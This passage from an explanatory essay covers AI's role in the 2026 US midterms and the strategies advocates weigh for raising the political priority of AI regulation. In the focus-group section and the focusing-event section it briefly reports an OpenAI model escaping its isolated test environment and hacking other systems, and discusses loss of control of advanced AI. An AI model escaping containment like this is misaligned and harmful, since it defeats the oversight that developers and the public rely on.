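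Party explains these results better than AI policy does. All five Democrats backed by the two main networks won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, but the nine candidates backed by Public First, the safety network, split five to four. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry network, Leading the Future, beat Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

The two newer groups' combined record of 11 wins out of 11 needs similar caution. It counts Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, twice because both groups opposed him. Gage also warns that most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national swing.

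The best evidence that public support for AI regulation affected an election comes from South Carolina. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive general-election race, according to Stan. The Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. But Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Andrews's advertisements accused Graham of promoting data centres instead of reducing living costs, so voters who responded to them might have been more concerned about prices than about AI.

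### Did AI decide votes?

AI came last, with 1%, in a post-election poll on what drove people's votes, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

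An NBC exit poll cited by Gage suggests a much larger role, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as evidence that data centres mattered, and points out that anger about them overlaps with anger about electricity prices. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

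Voters can call an issue a major factor without changing their vote because of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, disliking data centres rarely outweighed party loyalty.

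Results for individual candidates are no clearer. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had supported rapid AI development. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison to Republicans who kept similarly competitive seats, since Republican members were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats. Reason, however, mentions evidence that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. But campaigns may have used those advertisements more in difficult districts, and if candidates in both parties opposed data centres, neither could gain much from doing so.

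Voters had much more direct influence through local ballot measures, where they could decide about data centres without also choosing a party. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them, with little apparent difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate explained in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) why this can happen. Elections for office combine many issues in one choice, so a majority can lose on an issue that decides few people's votes. A ballot measure separates one issue from the rest, so the majority's view counts even if the issue is not a priority for them.

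The day after the election, Hashim (2026) similarly concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

### What politicians concluded

Campaigns had started treating AI as electorally useful before the results came in. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its public guidance to outside groups for almost half of the key battleground races, often to attack Republicans over tax breaks for developers.

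Some Republicans became more cautious as well. Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost in November and Shapiro won. Neither case proves that voters would have punished a different position, but Arnold's theory requires only that politicians believe they might.

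The new Congress is likely to give AI more attention. The law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight and advises AI developers to prepare for inquiries early in 2027 (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Another firm, Morrison Foerster, expects AI and data centres to feature prominently in investigations across committees (*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, reads the election results as support for AI guardrails and argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

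Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI in early 2027, possibly with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The defeat of industry-backed candidates could help by making members less afraid of Leading the Future, although the group still has more than $20 million. But Democrats disagree about what to pass. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) notes that the party won with many different types of candidate and little consensus.

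Passing a bill also requires Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that can delay a vote indefinitely. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members.

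## Should advocates try to raise AI's priority, and how?

A federal AI law needs votes from both parties, and advocates disagree about whether more public attention would win those votes or lose them. Some want to build a mass movement of people who will vote on AI. Others would start with harms people already worry about, such as lost jobs and dangers to children. A more cautious view is that negotiators should settle the most technical questions before the public takes an interest. Advocates could also draft bills now and wait for an accident or scandal to make them urgent.

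### Building a mass movement

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI until people know how to do so safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* sets out a plan in which volunteers protest, lobby politicians and recruit others until governments feel enough pressure to negotiate a treaty.

Alex McCoy, who leads work with left-wing groups at the advocacy organisation Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will deal with AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. That is a reason to organise for milder demands too. He doesn't think expert argument can match the industry's money, so he says people who fear a catastrophe need allies who are angry about surveillance, data centres, or AI's effects on jobs and children.

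Such a movement would try to create an issue public. The majority already agrees, so the movement wouldn't have to convert them. As in the hypothetical district described earlier, a small rise in the number of supporters who vote on the issue could change a politician's decision.

The movement is still small. Transformer estimates that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A London march the month before drew about 300, which PauseAI UK describes as the largest protest ever held solely about AI risks. PauseAI shared the march equally with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

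A newer group, Humans in Control, is planning for the 2028 presidential election. Its paid staff train volunteers to lead their own teams, focusing on states that vote early in the primaries, where candidates are still working out their positions. The group acknowledges that this could fail if in-person organising grows too slowly, or if people care about today's harms but don't want to organise around the risk of losing control of AI.

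In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the researcher and writer Anton Leicht objected that a movement could damage existing support for AI rules. Movements hold together by sticking to a demand, but useful demands on AI safety keep changing as the technology does. He pointed out that a campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would already be unworkable. If the safety message can't hold people together, general anger at technology companies could take over the movement. Leicht also expected opponents to dismiss genuine public concern as "astroturf" (a fake grassroots campaign) and to blame moderate policy groups for the movement's extremists. He preferred narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists.

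Opponents have since made the astroturf charge. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses Humans First of being a front for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. Such an accusation can do harm even if it is false. Extremists also pose a real risk. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol-bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer replies that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, decades of climate campaigning would probably have led to more violence than they have.

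Leicht's point about changing demands is harder to answer. A movement can ask for an outcome, as Humans in Control does when it says nobody should build AI that people cannot control. That demand won't become outdated when a new model comes out, but it leaves the difficult details to whoever drafts the law.

#### Keeping both parties on board

A movement that depends on one party will struggle to pass anything through a divided Senate. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* cites climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone, but their solutions resembled what the left already wanted, and threatened industries spent heavily to make the cause look left-wing. Activists made this easier by taking positions on unrelated issues. The essay advises safety groups to take positions only on AI and to cultivate champions in both parties. One reader objected that the left is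 the more natural ally because it already wants to restrain the AI industry.

Advocates have tried to work across party lines. In March 2026 Hardin (2026) announced a declaration of shared principles by faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. That September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon were due to appear at the same event, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

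By October, though, left and right were issuing separate demands. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation. Nine days later Humans First, by then a conservative-led group, published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Separate platforms may help each group win over its own side, but a Democrat who agrees with Humans First about safety might still reject its platform because of the visa restrictions.

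AI regulation divides voters less than climate does, but Democrats and Republicans still differ. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap is much wider than the few points separating the parties on specific safety rules in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### Leading with everyday harms

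Campaigners could also leave extinction aside at first and talk about problems people already recognise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

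In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly. Each respondent saw a typical message about three times, alongside different messages. Jobs scored best on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

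Respondents only chose between messages, so the scores show which themes they preferred. The researchers present the scores as a measure of how well each theme could mobilise people, but nobody in the survey signed a petition or contacted a representative. Even the lowest-scoring theme might move people more than saying nothing would. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say, and a single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental-health average.

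Another weakness of the result for jobs is that people in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about children scored lower on average but had the least varied scores, so they may be a safer choice for a campaign.

Other evidence suggests that talking about catastrophe can change how people see the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their initial estimate was already very high. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe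 without reducing concern about current harms. Neither result shows that people would give AI a higher priority. *The Argument*'s poll found that many voters already expect extinction and still put other issues first.

Campaigners may be able to combine current harms and future catastrophe in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they hear a message. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. This order worked with men and women and with conservatives and liberals, though focus groups can't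 show how the whole public would respond.

#### What Blue Rose Research measured

Blue Rose Research ran a much larger set of tests, combining survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media-style videos made on many topics between January 2025 and March 2026. It found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than other topics did. Blue Rose's sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

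The experiments measured support for a party, not demand for AI rules. The script doesn't mention safety testing or dangerous models. ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation over heavy regulation, dismisses the whole report as a Democratic messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). That goes too far, because the survey figures can be accurate whatever the firm's purpose. But a campaign that chose its messages by how much they helped Democrats would give Republicans a reason to oppose the attached policies.

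#### Will laws on everyday harms reduce larger risks?

The main objection to this approach is that if voters prioritize AI because they worry about jobs, the resulting laws may address only jobs. Congress could fund retraining, declare the problem solved and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in response that concern about one harm can lead to rules that cover others. A chatbot's part in a suicide might lead lawmakers to require safety testing before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They accept that lawmakers might instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

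Their example is about product safety, though, and the argument works less well for jobs. An inspector who can test a chatbot for harm to children may be able to learn to test a model for help with bioweapons, but an office wouldn't learn to do that by paying benefits to displaced workers. Jobs, the theme that scored highest in the survey, may therefore be the least useful for reducing catastrophic risk.

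#### What a message test cannot show

A *message test* is an experiment that shows people different messages and compares their answers afterwards. It can help a campaign choose between two scripts, but people usually answer within minutes of seeing the message, so the test doesn't show whether the effect will last until the next month, let alone until an election.

Most tests also leave out opponents' replies. A respondent who has just read about AI taking jobs hasn't heard the reply that regulation will send those jobs to China. Even if the message still persuades them after that reply, they may vote on prices or party loyalty as before. The message researcher Anat Shenker-Osorio argues more broadly, on the podcast Cross Tabs, that MaxDiff and randomised trials rarely reflect how people come across campaigns in real life. Outside a survey, many people would scroll past the message.

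### Keeping technical policy out of the spotlight

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht thinks that advocates who try to raise AI's priority misunderstand what they will get. Leicht argues that AI's benefits are hard to see because they spread thinly through the economy, and that some of its worst risks may give no clear sign until something goes wrong. Lay-offs at a local employer are much easier to notice. So when voters do start to care about AI, their picture of it may have little to do with its most important effects.

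Politicians then connect AI to whatever they already campaign on. Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporate power, calls for a pause, while the Republican senator Josh Hawley, a critic of large technology companies, attacks AI developers. After that, support for AI policy depends on how voters feel about these older grievances. If unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI, voters may still blame AI and demand action.

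High salience gives advocates political force, but they lose control over the details. Leicht thinks the loss of control matters less when the aim is to block something. The campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws brought together Nashville artists and people who fear extinction from AI, who only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium. To write a law, the same coalition would have to agree on which models it covers, who tests them and what happens when one fails.

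Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, need public pressure. He would keep public attention away from international treaties and rules for the most advanced models, because badly designed versions could do more harm than good. Heavy-handed rules might, for example, lead companies to use their most powerful systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

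#### Preparing for issues that will become salient anyway

Some AI issues will attract attention whatever advocates do, and Leicht advises having good proposals ready beforehand. On jobs, he expects populists to call for taxes on "tokens", the small units of text that AI models process. Advocates could persuade them early that a higher corporate income tax would be just as popular and work better. In an earlier essay, Leicht called this looking for "the best versions of bad ideas". For child safety, he suggested testing models for deception and flattery instead of relying on age checks. The tests would also help with more advanced systems, and negotiators couldn't easily drop them from a child safety bill as an unrelated extra.

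The AI Policy Institute found some support for the idea that voters will accept a better-designed alternative. When it asked about local data centres, 47% of respondents chose a centre with safeguards, more than chose a ban.

#### Two objections to staying quiet

One objection is that keeping voters out of such an important decision is undemocratic. Leicht says this troubles him too, but he answers that elected representatives are entitled to work on a solution during their terms, and that voters can then judge the result. He wants representatives to have until at least the next presidential election.

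This answer works only if voters can see what their representatives did. As Culpepper found with takeover rules, companies tend to do well when the public isn't watching. A quiet negotiation could therefore produce a law that is precise but weak, and few voters would know enough to punish anyone for it.

The other objection is that companies won't compromise unless the public forces them to. Leicht says it is rational for advocates to seek public pressure if the industry refuses every deal. In reply, he mostly warns the industry that refusing would gain it a few months without regulation, followed by much harsher rules. He also says that supporters of regulation have money and access to policymakers, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies. By one count, groups favouring stronger rules outspent the industry in the 2026 campaign, which supports his point about money.

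But the warning is credible only if voters might turn against the industry, so Leicht's quiet negotiators benefit from the movement he advises them not to build. Quiet negotiation may also be getting harder, since AI had already become a theme of campaign advertising by the autumn. AI as a whole is unlikely to return to obscurity, although narrow questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, might still escape public attention.

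Staying quiet may delay a split between the parties. Leicht expected a short opportunity for legislation after the midterms, before the presidential primaries begin in earnest around late 2027. In those primaries, Vice President JD Vance would have to defend the administration's record on AI against Republican critics such as Hawley, and left-wing Democrats could use the issue against moderates. Candidates who want to campaign on AI would have less reason to support legislation beforehand.

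### Preparing for a focusing event

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event, such as a disaster, that moves an issue up the political agenda. Advocates can't schedule one, but they can have a bill and sponsors ready. In 1962, for example, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten US drug regulation was in trouble when news spread that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a version of the bill within months. The law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety, so the existing draft shaped the law as much as the disaster did.

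AI has already had smaller events of this kind. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots received wide coverage. Searches are a rough measure of interest and can fade quickly. Organisers who already have volunteers have a better chance of using such events. Humans in Control says it is building teams that can switch to new targets as events change.

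The danger is that the event will be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. If an AI-designed disease killed millions of people, a bill passed the following month would protect only the survivors. If people permanently lost control of an advanced system, there might be no legislature left to pass a law. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. International controls came after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they could still prevent a larger war because the first use of the bomb had not ended civilisation.

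Waiting therefore makes sense only for dangers that give a survivable warning. Leicht cautions that such warnings might be hard to interpret. A model that escapes a test environment could look like a near-disaster to one expert and an ordinary software fault to another. The parties could also disagree about whom to blame, with one attacking the companies and the other a foreign government. If sponsors from both parties had already agreed on a bill, they would find it harder to retreat to those positions. Incident-reporting rules like California's could also help lawmakers act on a near miss.

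### Which policies suit which approach

A mass movement is best suited to simple demands that supporters can check for themselves, especially demands to stop something. Supporters can fill a town hall to oppose a data centre, or call senators in large numbers about a clause that would cancel state laws. They could also create pressure for a treaty to pause AI development, but specialists would have to work out how countries could verify each other's compliance.

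Campaigns about everyday harms are well suited to passing laws on those harms. Advocates who also want to reduce catastrophic risk have more to gain from campaigning on child safety than on job losses, because lawmakers could later extend testing and liability rules for chatbots to more dangerous models. Campaigns about job losses are better suited to changing taxes and benefits.

Quiet negotiation suits the parts of a law where a small drafting mistake could defeat its purpose, such as the definition of a covered model or the design of a safety test. Bills held ready for a focusing event can be more ambitious. They could include licensing for the most powerful systems, or a government power to shut one down, which might be too politically risky for most politicians to support in an ordinary year. But any rule that has to be in force before the first catastrophe must be passed some other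 way.

These approaches can also interfere with each other. A public campaign for a pause makes it harder to negotiate quietly over the same models, and a script that wins votes for Democrats may turn Republican senators against a safety bill that needs their votes.
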